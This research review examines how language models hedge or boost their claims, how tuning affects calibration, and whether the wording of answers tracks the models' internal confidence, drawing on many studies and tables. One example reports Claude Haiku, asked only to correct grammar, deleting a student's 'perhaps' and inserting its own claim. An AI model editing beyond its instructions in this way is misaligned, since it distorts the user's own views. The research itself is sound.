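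If a discipline's conventions lead everyone to write "these results suggest" before their conclusions, the phrase doesn't help distinguish sound conclusions from unsound ones. Publishing rules may have a similar effect. Herzenstein and colleagues found that adding the text of papers' abstracts to background information didn't help predict replication, and they point out that many journals prescribe how authors should write abstracts.

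Even a sincere hedge is imprecise. Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, treat each phrase as a range of probabilities instead of a single number. They illustrate "maybe" with a bell-like curve centred on 50%, where about 31% of uses would mean a probability below 25% or above 75%. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025) adds that context changes the meaning, so "probably pneumonia" and "probably pneumonia given patient history" convey different degrees of certainty. It also notes that experts assign inconsistent probabilities to such phrases.

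Some of this noise is a problem for researchers who use word lists to identify hedges, but not for models. A model that processes the whole sentence can learn that "I think you meant to write" usually introduces a correction. Learning from text alone whether a doctor wrote "possibly" out of doubt or to avoid blame is much harder, because the wording may be identical.

### What models learned from these patterns

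Models did learn roughly what the words mean. In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025), several models matched expressions of certainty with probabilities. All of them put "almost certain" and "highly likely" near the top and weaker expressions much lower, and most of their numbers were close to human judgments. But a model can know that "probably" means about 70% without using it for claims that are right about 70% of the time.

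Hedges and boosters in a prompt also affect language models' answers. In a 2023 experiment by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-3 was right 47% of the time after hedges such as "I think it's" and 40% of the time after boosters such as "I'm certain it's". The researchers wrote fifty templates of this kind and placed each one after a question for the model to complete. The questions came from four datasets covering trivia, Google searches, capital cities and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*.

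The test was also run on five other models. Hedges scored higher in all but the smallest of the six, by about 3 points for GPT-4 (82% against 79%). All of these models are now several generations old, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

The researchers traced the effect largely to factive verbs, which presuppose that what follows is true, as in "We realize it's...". On capital cities, that phrase reduced GPT-3's accuracy to 14%, while many other templates gave a perfect score. "We realize it's" is an odd way to begin an answer to a trivia question, so the model may have continued it as some other kind of text. The researchers checked whether unfamiliar wording in general could explain the results, and found almost no correlation between a template's predictability and the answers' accuracy.

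The Stack Exchange counts support only part of the researchers' suggestion that models had copied the pattern from question-and-answer sites. "I know" accounts for the whole imbalance in boosters, and none of the fifty templates used it, although "We know it's" was similar. For phrases like "I'm certain it's", the Stack Exchange counts are too small and too even to explain why accuracy fell. Hedges were more frequent in answers, however, and this could have helped accuracy with the hedged templates.

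After a hedge, GPT-3 also spread its probability more evenly over the alternatives to its preferred answer, which fits what a hedge means. Its accuracy rose even though it did not assign higher probability to the right answers.

The model handled numerical expressions of confidence less reliably. On trivia questions, it answered correctly only 57% of the time after "I'm 90% sure it's". In 21 of 28 comparisons, it gave the right answer a lower probability after a template with "100%" than after the same template with "90%". The researchers connected this with phrases such as "not 100% sure" in the training text.

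They also tried to teach GPT-3 to hedge by showing it 50 examples in which a hedge followed every answer whose probability was below 0.5. On new questions, its hedged answers were right 74% of the time and its plain ones 83%. When the examples instead used boosters for the more probable answers, boosted and plain answers were about equally accurate, at 80% and 79%. The hedging result suggests that even 50 examples can teach a model to hedge somewhat informatively if the examples match the model's own confidence.

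More recent work doesn't reproduce the advantage for hedges. In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) turned each of 7,731 facts into a set of complete statements, one true and the rest false, such as "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan" and "Balach Marri died in Iran". A model passed if it gave the true statement the highest probability. The researchers then inserted "possibly" or "certainly" into all the statements.

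"Possibly" lowered accuracy by 2.7 points on average and "certainly" by 1.4, and "possibly" had the larger effect in 29 of the 35 models. Statements of numerical confidence lowered accuracy by 5.6 points at "0% confident" and by steadily less at higher percentages, down to 3.6 points at "100% confident", so GPT-3's trouble with "100%" no longer appeared.

The two experiments differ in ways that could explain the reversal. In the 2023 experiment, the model had to complete an answer that began with the template, and many of the boosters contained factive verbs. Kissling and colleagues placed a single adverb inside a finished sentence and limited the model to fixed alternatives. "I'm certain it's" is also conversational, while "certainly" could appear in an encyclopedia. If models had learned a general rule that confident wording goes with wrong answers, it should have appeared in both experiments.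 The 2023 result more likely reflects what usually follows particular phrases in particular kinds of text.

"Possibly" improved calibration fairly consistently. Most of the models were overconfident, and the word brought their probabilities closer to their accuracy. "Certainly" had mixed effects, and in two Gemma chat models it reduced overconfidence, though its meaning would suggest the opposite. These models had apparently learned to give less weight to a statement that someone else had hedged. Adding a hedge themselves when their own probabilities are low is a separate ability.

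## Hedging rates of base models, chat models and human writers compared

Base models hedge about as often as the human text they continue. Chat models use fewer conversational hedges such as "something like" than people do, but at least as many words like "may" and "could". The measured effect of later training therefore depends partly on which words researchers count. It also depends on the human text they choose for comparison, because a chat model can hedge less than forum users and more than encyclopedia writers.

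### Making the comparison fair

Most researchers measure hedging by searching for listed words and dividing the number of matches by the length of the text. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026), an experiment in which teams of AI agents wrote reports, used a list of 51 single words and 18 phrases. Its program matched the phrases first and hid them from the single-word search, so that "it is possible" did not also count as "possible". But the list includes "roughly" and "typically", which rarely express doubt.

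The setting can also change hedging rates a great deal. In that experiment, reports from teams with a hierarchy contained about 53% more hedges per 1,000 words than those from teams without one. A model's hedging rate therefore applies only to the kind of task used to measure it.

Researchers can instead ask people to judge how certain an answer sounds, or train a classifier on their judgments. This can catch doubt that a word list misses, but raters often disagree. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, three raters per language sorted a model's expressions into weak, moderate and strong certainty. Their agreement ranged from 0.26 in Mandarin to 0.45 in English, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

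The unit of counting matters too. Suppose a writer uses 5 hedges per 1,000 words, scattered at random. The chance that an answer of n words contains at least one is

1 − e^(−0.005n).

If a model hedges an average of once every 200 words, and each word is equally likely to be a hedge, about 10% of its 20-word answers and 78% of its 300-word answers will contain at least one hedge. Counting the share of answers with a hedge can therefore make a model that writes long answers look more cautious than a terse one, even if it hedges no more often per word.

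Stock disclaimers cause a similar problem. Developers might train a chat model to end every medical answer with "This may not apply to you, so ask a doctor." A word search counts that "may" as a hedge, although it appears in every medical answer, right or wrong. Such disclaimers raise the hedging rate, and none of the counts below separates them from other hedges.

The choice of human text can reverse the conclusion about whether a chat model hedges more or less than human writers. Suppose encyclopedia articles contain 4 hedges per 1,000 words and forum posts contain 15. A collection that is 70% encyclopedia articles and 30% forum posts then averages 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 15 = 7.3. The table compares each of these rates with that of a chat model that uses 5 hedges per 1,000 words.

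| Invented human text | Hedges per 1,000 words | The chat model hedges |
|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia articles | 4 | 25% more |
| Forum posts | 15 | 67% less |
| The 70/30 mixture | 7.3 | 32% less |

The apparent effect of later training on hedging depends on the baseline. Compared with the mixture, later training might seem to have removed a third of the model's hedges. But a base model that copied encyclopedias perfectly would use only 4, so later training would have added one.

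Researchers can avoid this problem by giving a model the first part of a human text and comparing its continuation with the author's own. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) built a public collection this way, which they describe in *AI Brown and AI Koditex*. For the English part, they took 500 texts from many genres, gave each model the first 500 words of each, and kept the remaining 1,500 or so for comparison.

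Base models simply continued the text. Chat models tended to summarise it or answer questions in it, so the researchers had to tell them to continue in the same style. The two kinds of model therefore get slightly different prompts even in a matched comparison. A chat model may also write differently when it imitates a novelist on request than when it answers a user's question.

### Deployed models on exam questions

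In the same study as the trivia game with Marvin, Zhou and colleagues measured how often chat models use markers. They gave 284 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, to nine models publicly available in 2023, three each from OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA-2 and Anthropic's Claude families.

They asked each question with 49 different prompts, in 125,244 queries total. One prompt requested only an answer, eight requested step-by-step reasoning, 24 asked the model to indicate its certainty, and 16 asked for both reasoning and certainty. To find the markers, they read through the answers, wrote search patterns, and checked random samples by hand until the patterns were more than 90% accurate. The final list had 76 boosters and 105 hedges.

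When the prompt only requested an answer, 5% of answers contained a marker of any kind. The share was 16% with step-by-step reasoning and 65% when the prompt asked for markers. The paper's summary table also contains figures of 0% and 3% for the first two kinds of prompt, but those can't be totals. The table gives an average of 57% for the other 48 prompts, which works only if step-by-step prompts produced markers about 16% of the time:

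(8 × 16 + 24 × 71 + 16 × 57) / 48 ≈ 57.

If the 16% were 3%, the average would be 55%. The 0% and 3% would make more sense as rates for boosters or hedges alone.

Across those 48 prompts, 20% of answers contained boosters and 14% contained hedges. Many of the other markers were probably phrases such as "I'm fairly certain", which the researchers put in a category between the two.

The wording of the prompts doesn't seem to explain the preference for boosters. The 16 prompts that asked for reasoning and certainty were split evenly between inviting doubt and inviting confidence, yet they produced boosters in 24% of answers and hedges in 20%. The gap was wider for the 24 prompts that left the choice to the model, with boosters in 24% of answers and hedges in 15%. Six of the nine models used significantly more boosters than hedges. Two of the smaller models, LLaMA-2 7B and Claude Instant, used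 more hedges.

Answers with boosters were wrong 47% of the time and answers with hedges 68%, compared with 75% for random guessing, so the markers carried some information about accuracy. Part of the gap between boosted and hedged answers could come from pooling nine models of very different ability, since stronger models may both use more boosters and make fewer errors. Boosters appeared in 17% of all wrong answers, and the published averages imply that hedges appeared in about as many. Roughly two thirds of the wrong answers therefore had neither.

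The 5% figure, which best reflects what ordinary users saw, comes from one prompt. Multiple-choice questions also give models little opportunity to hedge, since "(B)" is a complete answer. Sadi and colleagues tested more recent models, which hedged about 17% of their answers to open factual questions, but the tasks differ too much to tell whether models have become more cautious.

### The same test before and after preference tuning

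Zhou and colleagues then gave the same kinds of prompt to models from earlier stages of training. In the GPT family, they compared the base model davinci with text-davinci-002, which had supervised fine-tuning, and text-davinci-003, which had preference tuning as well. They also compared LLaMA-2 base models with their chat versions.

The base models and text-davinci-002 used more hedges than boosters, while the preference-tuned models used more boosters than hedges. The researchers conclude that preference tuning introduces the tendency to favor boosters. The result for text-davinci-002 suggests that imitating example answers did not make boosters outnumber hedges.

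Several confounds limit this comparison. OpenAI built text-davinci-002 on a newer base model than davinci, so the two differ in pretraining as well as fine-tuning. The LLaMA-2 comparison holds pretraining constant, but Meta's chat models went through both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, so it can't separate the effects of those stages. Base models also don't reliably follow instructions. Given a prompt about certainty and doubt, a base model may keep writing about them without using the markers to describe its answer.

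The balance between hedges and boosters can shift toward boosters even when the hedging rate rises. Suppose a base model hedges in 10% of its answers and uses boosters in 5%, while its chat version hedges in 15% and uses boosters in 25%. The chat version hedges more often than the base model, but it uses boosters more often than hedges.

The request for markers may even have caused the reversal. The OpenAssistant reward model scored plain openings highest, boosted ones next and hedged ones lowest, so when a prompt requires a marker, a booster is the best option left for a model tuned on such scores. Preference tuning could therefore make chat models favour boosters when someone asks for a marker, and use fewer markers of both kinds otherwise.

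### People and models continuing the same text

The most detailed counts without such a request come from Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*. They gave six models the first 500 words or so of each human text, asked for 500 more in the same style, and compared the result with the original continuation. Their main collection has 8,290 texts, including academic papers, news, fiction, blogs, speech and scripts. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, and the base and tuned versions of two sizes of Llama 3.

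The researchers counted 66 features from Douglas Biber's work on registers. The table shows those closest to hedges, boosters and mentions of sources, along with words of obligation. The human column gives uses per 1,000 tokens. Each of the other columns gives two models' rates as percentages of the human rate.

| Feature | Human writers | Llama 3 base | Llama 3 tuned | GPT-4o and Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
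| Hedges, such as "something like" and "almost" | 1.3 | 89%, 92% | 62%, 67% | 50%, 63% |
| Possibility modals: "can", "may", "might", "could" | 5.7 | 99%, 99% | 111%, 116% | 104%, 144% |
| "Seem" and "appear" | 0.7 | 99%, 105% | 128%, 140% | 131%, 179% |
| Downtoners, such as "barely" and "nearly" | 1.9 | 68%, 73% | 57%, 60% | 118%, 155% |
| Amplifiers, such as "extremely" | 2.1 | 85%, 85% | 40%, 45% | 46%, 63% |
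| Public verbs, such as "say" and "claim" | 6.8 | 112%, 119% | 65%, 67% | 53%, 63% |
| Necessity modals, such as "must" and "should" | 1.3 | 137%, 143% | 51%, 54% | 78%, 105% |

Judging by the first row, tuning seems to be the main reason the models hedge less than people. The base models hedge about 10% less than human writers and the tuned Llama models about 35% less, so roughly a quarter of the shortfall was there before tuning.

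But Biber's hedges are a small, mostly conversational group of phrases, and the two rows below them show the opposite pattern. By the combined rate of the first three rows, tuned models hedge slightly more than people do. Human writers average about 7.7 uses per 1,000 tokens, the base models 7.5 or 7.6, the tuned Llama models 8.1 to 8.4, and the GPT-4o models 8.0 to 9.8.

Neither count is quite right. The wider one consists mostly of possibility modals, including "can", which usually describes an ability, as in "These schemes can reduce pollution." If tuned models use "can" more often but not "might", the increase doesn't reflect more doubt. A better count would separate "can" from "might".

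Amplifiers fall even more sharply than hedges in the tuned Llama models, though they are only a rough measure of boosters because many strengthen a description rather than a claim. The drop is consistent with a reward that favours plain wording, but it differs from what Zhou and colleagues found when they asked models to use epistemic markers, where the models preferred boosters.

### A shift towards informational prose

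Later training might remove conversational hedges without any bias against doubt. If it leads a model to write more like an encyclopedia, the model will drop "something like" along with contractions and other signs of casual speech. Reinhart and colleagues found that tuned models wrote in a dense, noun-heavy style even when they were supposed to match informal speech.

The mix of genres would make this effect look larger. Speech, scripts, fiction and blogs make up 69% of the texts in the main collection, and the rest are academic papers and news. A large drop in hedging in dialogue could therefore lower the average even if tuned models hedged as often as before in news and academic prose.

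Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, provide some support for this idea. They placed their matched continuations on six scales, one of which runs from involved, conversational writing to informational writing. Conversational hedges and amplifiers are among the features that place a text at the involved end.

Most models moved the texts towards the informational end. The base version of Llama 3.1 matched human style most closely, with an average shift about as large as the difference between the two halves of the human texts. The chat version of GPT-3.5 differed from the text-completion version mainly in fiction, and relatively little in press and academic writing. However, OpenAI had already tuned the completion version to some extent, so this isn't a clean comparison with a base model.

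If hedges follow the same pattern, tuning changes the tone of a chat model's stories much more than that of its factual answers. The copying explanation would then mostly hold, because later training would select an expository register whose low hedging rate the model had learned in pretraining. Reinhart and colleagues have released the feature counts for their texts, so this could be tested by calculating hedging rates separately for news and academic writing.

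### Missing sources and missing obligations

Chat models seem to use fewer of the attributions that reporters attach to doubtful claims. In *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026) gave models the headline and first three words of New York Times articles and asked for an opening paragraph. The newspaper's paragraphs used constructions such as "Critics said..." more often than the recent tuned models' paragraphs did.

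The counts of public verbs suggest that this loss comes from later training. Base models used these verbs slightly more than human writers did, while tuned models used them only 53% to 67% as often. The counts also include dialogue in fiction, so they don't directly measure attribution in factual writing.

A model given only a headline also has no real critic to quote. Gude and colleagues found that newer models avoided names, dates and measurements as well, and suggest that these models are more careful about making false statements. If so, the caution that stops a model from inventing a source can also make its text sound more certain, by turning "Critics said the plan was too expensive" into "The plan faced concerns over cost."

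Obligation words such as "should" and "have to" offer another test of whether a habit of wording comes from pretraining, though they aren't hedges. *The Deontic Gap* (Hart, Allred and colleagues, 2026) found that people used such words 25.7 times per 10,000 words in short stories, compared with 7.6 times for GPT-4o and only 9.7 for the much newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. In replies to people seeking advice or moral judgments, human rates were about 48 for advice and 51 for moral judgments, while eleven models, including GPT-5, ranged from 13 to 33.5.

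Hart and colleagues attribute much of the hedging gap to the formal prose in pretraining data, because models from separate developers all show the gap. They also found that the hedging rates of people and models overlapped in encyclopedic text, as one would expect if chat models use an encyclopedic style in every kind of writing.

The base models' output is evidence against this explanation. In the continuations that Reinhart and colleagues collected, base models used necessity modals about 40% more often than people did, while the tuned versions of the same models used them about half as often. If formal pretraining text had caused the shortage, the base models should have shown it too. Developers use similar training methods after pretraining, which could produce a similar gap in all their models.

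The two studies count slightly different words, and Hart and colleagues accept that both stages of training probably matter. But the resemblance between a chat model's writing and formal prose is weak evidence that the model acquired its tone in pretraining.

### Essays, meetings and medical notes

Other comparisons mostly find that people hedge more than models, though the differences are often small. According to Reinhart and colleagues, Jiang and Hyland (2024) found fewer markers of the writer's stance towards a claim in ChatGPT's argumentative essays than in students' essays. Hart and colleagues describe a study by Yao and Liu (2025) in which ChatGPT hedged significantly less than human writers of academic book reviews but expressed attitudes such as praise or surprise more often.

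*Human and LLM Facilitation in Collaborative Design Meetings* (2026) compared people who led design meetings with a Llama model in the same role and found a slight gap in hedging. The people's turns contained 116 hedges and the model's 94. The difference in hedge density was statistically significant but was the weakest of the study's five main results, and at least half of the turns on each side contained no hedges.

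Clinicians' edits give a more practical comparison, since a clinician who adds a hedge to an AI draft presumably thinks the draft needs one. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) looked at 62,811 passages that clinicians had replaced in AI-drafted medical notes. About 8.1% of the passages contained a hedge before the edit and 10.8% after it. The clinicians removed 6,990 hedges and added 10,381.

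Clinicians also inserted new text containing 77,981 hedges, but this count is weak evidence about the drafts, because longer notes usually contain more hedges. The rewritten passages aren't typical of the drafts either, since clinicians presumably left alone passages they found satisfactory. The increase suggests that the drafts had too few hedges in some places, but it doesn't show how often.

Models can also remove hedges from human writing. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked three models to revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars. In one example, a student wrote that "perhaps" America was not ready for such cars. Claude Haiku, asked to correct only the grammar, deleted "perhaps" and added its own condition about efficient implementation. One example can't establish how often this happens.

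In a separate experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues asked people to write about whether money leads to happiness. Extensive use of a language model led to a nearly 70% increase in essays that took no side. These essays could still sound overconfident, because a text can be neutral without hedging. For example, the sentence "Money makes some people happier and others more anxious" takes no side but expresses no uncertainty.

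### Differences between languages

If models copy their tone from pretraining text, they should hedge more in languages whose speakers hedge more. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* tested GPT-4o and two tuned Llama 3.1 models on 7,494 multiple-choice questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. Earlier linguistic research had found more hedging in Japanese, and more expressions of certainty in German and Mandarin.

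GPT-4o broadly followed these norms. In Japanese, 59% of its markers expressed weak certainty, compared with 4% in English and 9% in French. Strong certainty accounted for 42% of its markers in English, 53% in German and 80% in Mandarin.

This looks like good evidence of copying, but the prompts may have contributed. Each one included five certain and five uncertain example answers, with expressions that speakers of the language had suggested. The typical Japanese expression of doubt may be weaker than the typical English one, and the model could have copied that difference from the examples. It could also have learned the norms during later training, from human judges and example answers in each language.

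The small Japanese base models in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, however, expressed uncertainty less often than the English ones. They had not been prompted to use uncertainty markers, so their output may reflect the register of their training text rather than the conversational norms of Japanese.

More hedging in a language doesn't necessarily make the remaining confident answers reliable. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* reports that GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% in Mandarin. Averaged over the five languages, the error rate for such answers was 15% for GPT-4o, 39% for the larger Llama model and 49% for the smaller one. GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were slightly more accurate than its weakly worded ones, but the Llama models showed no significant difference.

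### How the predictions fare

The Llama 3 base models hedged about as often as the people whose text they continued, on both the narrow and the wider count of hedges, as the copying explanation predicts. Because the collection covered many genres, the close match also suggests that the models adapt to the register, but the averages can't show whether the same model hedges more in a forum thread than in an encyclopedia article.

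The preference-tuning explanation predicts that chat models hedge less than their base models. The chat models did use fewer conversational hedges, but not fewer possibility modals. They also used fewer amplifiers and public verbs, so later training clearly changes how they present claims. The counts don't show whether this happens in expository prose, where the two explanations' predictions differ most.

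Comparing models' hedging rates with those of human writers also can't show whether models hedge enough, because a model that makes more factual errors than the writers do needs to hedge more often.

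## Whether models hold uncertainty that their wording leaves out

A model that makes more factual errors than human writers can hedge usefully only if something inside it distinguishes its guesses from the facts it has learned. If the copying explanation is right, the model's probabilities should distinguish the two, as in the example of Clara and Emil.

In much of the research on this question, models rate their own confidence, for example as a percentage. These results may not apply to how confident their ordinary answers sound.

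### Base models' probabilities

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) ran more than 650 tests on models from several families. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers meant "Paris", the model's confidence was 70%. Nearly all base models that answered directly, in a word or a sentence, were well calibrated on both trivia and mathematics, and small models did about as well as large ones.

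The next-token loss explains why. Suppose a model gives its preferred answers a probability of 70%, but they are right only 60% of the time. If each question has just two possible answers, its average loss is

−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 ≈ 0.70 nats.

Lowering the probability to 60% reduces the loss to 0.67, so training should push the model toward the lower probability. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss. They have only partial proofs that training finds these adjustments, and they expect it to find them only when the model can predict, before it starts writing, how its answers will be distributed.

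A model that gives every answer the same confidence can still be well calibrated, so good calibration doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence separates likely errors from likely correct answers. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for a signal that does. They recorded a base model's activations, the numbers it computes at each token, at the end of a question and before it began to answer. They then fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of those numbers, to predict how often the model would answer correctly over 50 attempts. For a Qwen base model, the predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy. The probe may partly detect which questions are hard for any model, but that difficulty would also be a good reason to hedge.

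### What tuning does to internal confidence

Kadavath and colleagues found an early sign that tuning disturbs this calibration. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), a model tuned with human feedback appeared badly miscalibrated, but raising its temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem. Temperature controls how evenly a model spreads its probability. With two possible answers, a temperature of 2.5 changes the odds to

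new odds = old odds^(1/2.5).

Odds of 99 to 1 become about 6 to 1, so a confidence of 99% falls to 86%, while 75% falls to 61%. The order of the answers by confidence stays the same. Tuning had apparently exaggerated the differences in that model's confidence without erasing them.

OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report is another common source for the claim that tuning harms calibration. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested the claim on six newer models. They also separated the effect of tuning from that of the chat format, the markers that label user and assistant turns. For multiple-choice questions from MMLU, the table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between the probability a model assigned to an answer and how often answers given that probability were right.

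| Model | Base | Tuned, no chat format | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |
| Average | 6.2 | 19.3 | 22.0 |

The average error grows by 16 points, about 13 from tuning and the rest from the chat format. The tuned models answered more questions correctly, but their confidence was a less reliable indicator of which answers were correct.

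These models had been through several kinds of tuning, so the table can't show which kind worsened calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model, though this covers only one model family. The base version and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were fairly well calibrated, while the version that also had preference tuning was much worse. That fits their theory, because supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining and preference tuning doesn't.

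Tuning may therefore have inflated a chat model's internal confidence in some of the errors it states without hedging. In those cases, the model has little uncertainty for its wording to leave out.

### How closely tone follows internal confidence

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, compared four tuned models' internal uncertainty on trivia questions with how doubtful their answers sounded. They estimated internal uncertainty from how much the meaning of sampled answers varied, and used a separate language model to rate how doubtful the answers sounded. The correlation between the two averaged about 0.3 for the three smaller models and 0.6 for the largest, Llama 3.1 70B.

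Refusals make the relation between worded and internal uncertainty look weaker than it is. A model that answers "I don't know" every time sounds very uncertain, but its answers all have the same meaning, so its measured internal uncertainty is low. The smaller Llama model refused 43% of the questions in the PopQA dataset, where the correlation was only 0.05, and 5% of those in TriviaQA, where it was 0.59.

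Ji and colleagues then looked for the source of doubtful wording in the models' activations. They averaged a model's activations for the questions it had answered most doubtfully and subtracted the average for those it had answered most confidently. The difference is a direction in activation space. Adding it while the model was writing made the answers sound more doubtful, and subtracting it made them sound more certain. A direction found with one set of questions also worked on the others.

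They used this to correct the models' tone. When a detector predicted that an answer would be wrong, they added the direction in proportion to the gap between the model's internal uncertainty and its expressed doubt. The table shows the results before and after this correction, averaged over three datasets.

| Model | Correlation | Confident wrong answers | Refusals | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
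| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.34 → 0.55 | 32.4% → 22.3% | 19.1% → 27.9% | 48.5% → 46.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.28 → 0.60 | 46.9% → 29.1% | 7.8% → 21.2% | 45.3% → 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.32 → 0.39 | 48.1% → 34.6% | 16.2% → 22.1% | 35.7% → 34.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.60 → 0.76 | 29.7% → 23.5% | 6.1% → 10.1% | 64.1% → 62.9% |

A little under half of the fall in confident errors came from models wording wrong answers more doubtfully, and most of the rest came from models refusing to answer. Pushing the activations in a random direction also reduced confident errors. On TriviaQA, the smaller Llama model's rate fell from 23.3% to 20.1% with a random push and to 19.0% with the real direction. The real direction did much better than a random one on the other two datasets, with a rate of 26.2% compared with 35.2% on one of them.

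Still, the experiment shows that these models can express doubt in words, and that their internal uncertainty can be used to help determine where they should. Ji and colleagues didn't test base models, so the results don't show which stage of training left the models' wording so loosely connected to their internal uncertainty.

The link between wording and certainty is also weak in longer answers. In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) had a GPT-4 model judge political statements as true or false and explain why. The correlation between how assertive the explanations sounded and how certain the model was of its verdict was only 0.3. In a later survey it fell to about 0.05, but the researchers had asked a model to rewrite some of those explanations to sound more or less assertive, which would weaken any link with certainty. Their measure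 of certainty also started from a score the model assigned itself, so it was not purely internal.

*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) examined the working that reasoning models write before they answer. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answered 63% of competition mathematics problems correctly, but only 6% of the questions in HLE, a set of very hard expert questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the decisiveness of its wording fell only from 0.83 to 0.68, and its internal confidence fell by only between 0.05 and 0.18, depending on the measure. These scores describe steps in the working, not final answers, so the comparison with accuracy is rough. But it suggests that the model may have had little doubt to express, even on very hard questions.

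The measures of internal confidence also disagreed. For another model, QwQ-32B, average confidence on HLE was 0.82 by a method based on activations and 0.61 by one based on token probabilities. The decisiveness of its wording was 0.55, so the model sounded far less certain than it was by the first method and only slightly less by the second. The token-based method divides its raw score by 8 to fit the scale, and a different divisor would change the size of the gap. Results that depend on how answers rank by confidence, such as correlations, are less sensitive to such choices.

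### Whether particular hedges track confidence

Liu and Cohan found that the confidence behind a given marker varied between datasets, but they had instructed their models to use at most one marker per sentence when uncertain. Their results therefore concern hedging in response to a prompt.

Within one dataset, a marker's average internal confidence predicted the model's confidence in new sentences to within 8 to 16 percentage points. Applying the averages to a different dataset raised the error to between 12 and 29 points. For most models, markers ranked in a similar order across datasets, but much of that consistency came from counting plain statements as a kind of marker. Without plain statements, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

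These models seem to distinguish hedged sentences from unhedged ones more consistently than they distinguish "probably" from "possibly". A reader may therefore learn something from whether a model hedges, but little from which hedge it uses.

### Confidence stated on request

Tian and colleagues reported in *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) that the probabilities ChatGPT and GPT-4 stated in words were better calibrated than the models' token probabilities. This made asking for a number look like a way around poor internal calibration. But stated probabilities can match accuracy on average without reflecting the model's confidence in a particular answer.

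In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 30 models answer questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. They compared each rating with the probability the model gave to its chosen answer. Across individual questions, the correlation between the two averaged only 0.135.

| | Base models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between stated and internal confidence | 0.118 | 0.172 |
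| Calibration error of stated confidence | 19.1 points | 28.7 points |

The difference in correlation could be due to chance, but the difference in calibration error is too large to be. Tuning made the ratings less accurate, but in base models they were already almost unrelated to internal confidence. This counts against the idea that tuning broke a link that pretraining had created. But the base models needed two worked examples to learn the format, and the ratings in such examples strongly affected the ratings that models gave. Copying the examples may therefore partly explain the weak correlation in base models.

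Zhang and colleagues describe stated confidence as a lossy channel. If a model rates nearly every answer 8 or 9, the ratings can't preserve differences in its internal probabilities. Criticising the model, praising it or adding irrelevant text all raised its ratings and weakened their link to internal confidence. Asking it to report its internal probabilities didn't help significantly.

Models' confidence ratings may reflect a real assessment of their answers even if the ratings are only weakly linked to token probabilities. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) examines where the ratings come from, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. The model received a trivia question, its own earlier answer, a line break, and then a request to rate its confidence. A model processes text from left to right, so its activations at the line break can't depend on the request that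 follows. If they already determine the rating, the model must have assessed the answer before it read the request. The researchers tested this in six steps.

1. They added a "high confidence" or "low confidence" direction to the activations at different tokens. This changed the rating when they did it at the line break or at the last token before the rating, but not at the token just after the line break.

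2. They replaced the answer with averaged activations, which pushed ratings to the lowest level. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone brought back part of the original confidence.

3. They replaced the activations at the line break with an average over confident and unconfident cases. This partly disrupted the ratings, so the model was using what was there.

4. They copied the activations at the line break from a question with a low rating to one with a high rating. The second rating fell, although its question and answer had not changed. Swaps between two questions with high ratings had no such effect.

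5. They fitted probes to the activations. Those at the line break explained 38% of the variation in ratings, compared with 10% for six measures of token probability combined.

6. They stopped the last token before the rating from drawing on the question and answer directly, which made almost no difference. With a shorter prompt, cutting it off from the line break changed about 21% of ratings, twice as many as in a control test.

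Together these steps are strong evidence that the model assesses an answer as it finishes reading it and stores the result. The researchers also searched the answers for hedges such as "maybe" and "probably" and found none, though the answers were only a few words long and had little room for them. The model still had information about the answers' quality that the wording didn't show. Its ratings separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.71, well above the 0.56 that Sadi and colleagues found for unprompted wording, though on different models and questions.

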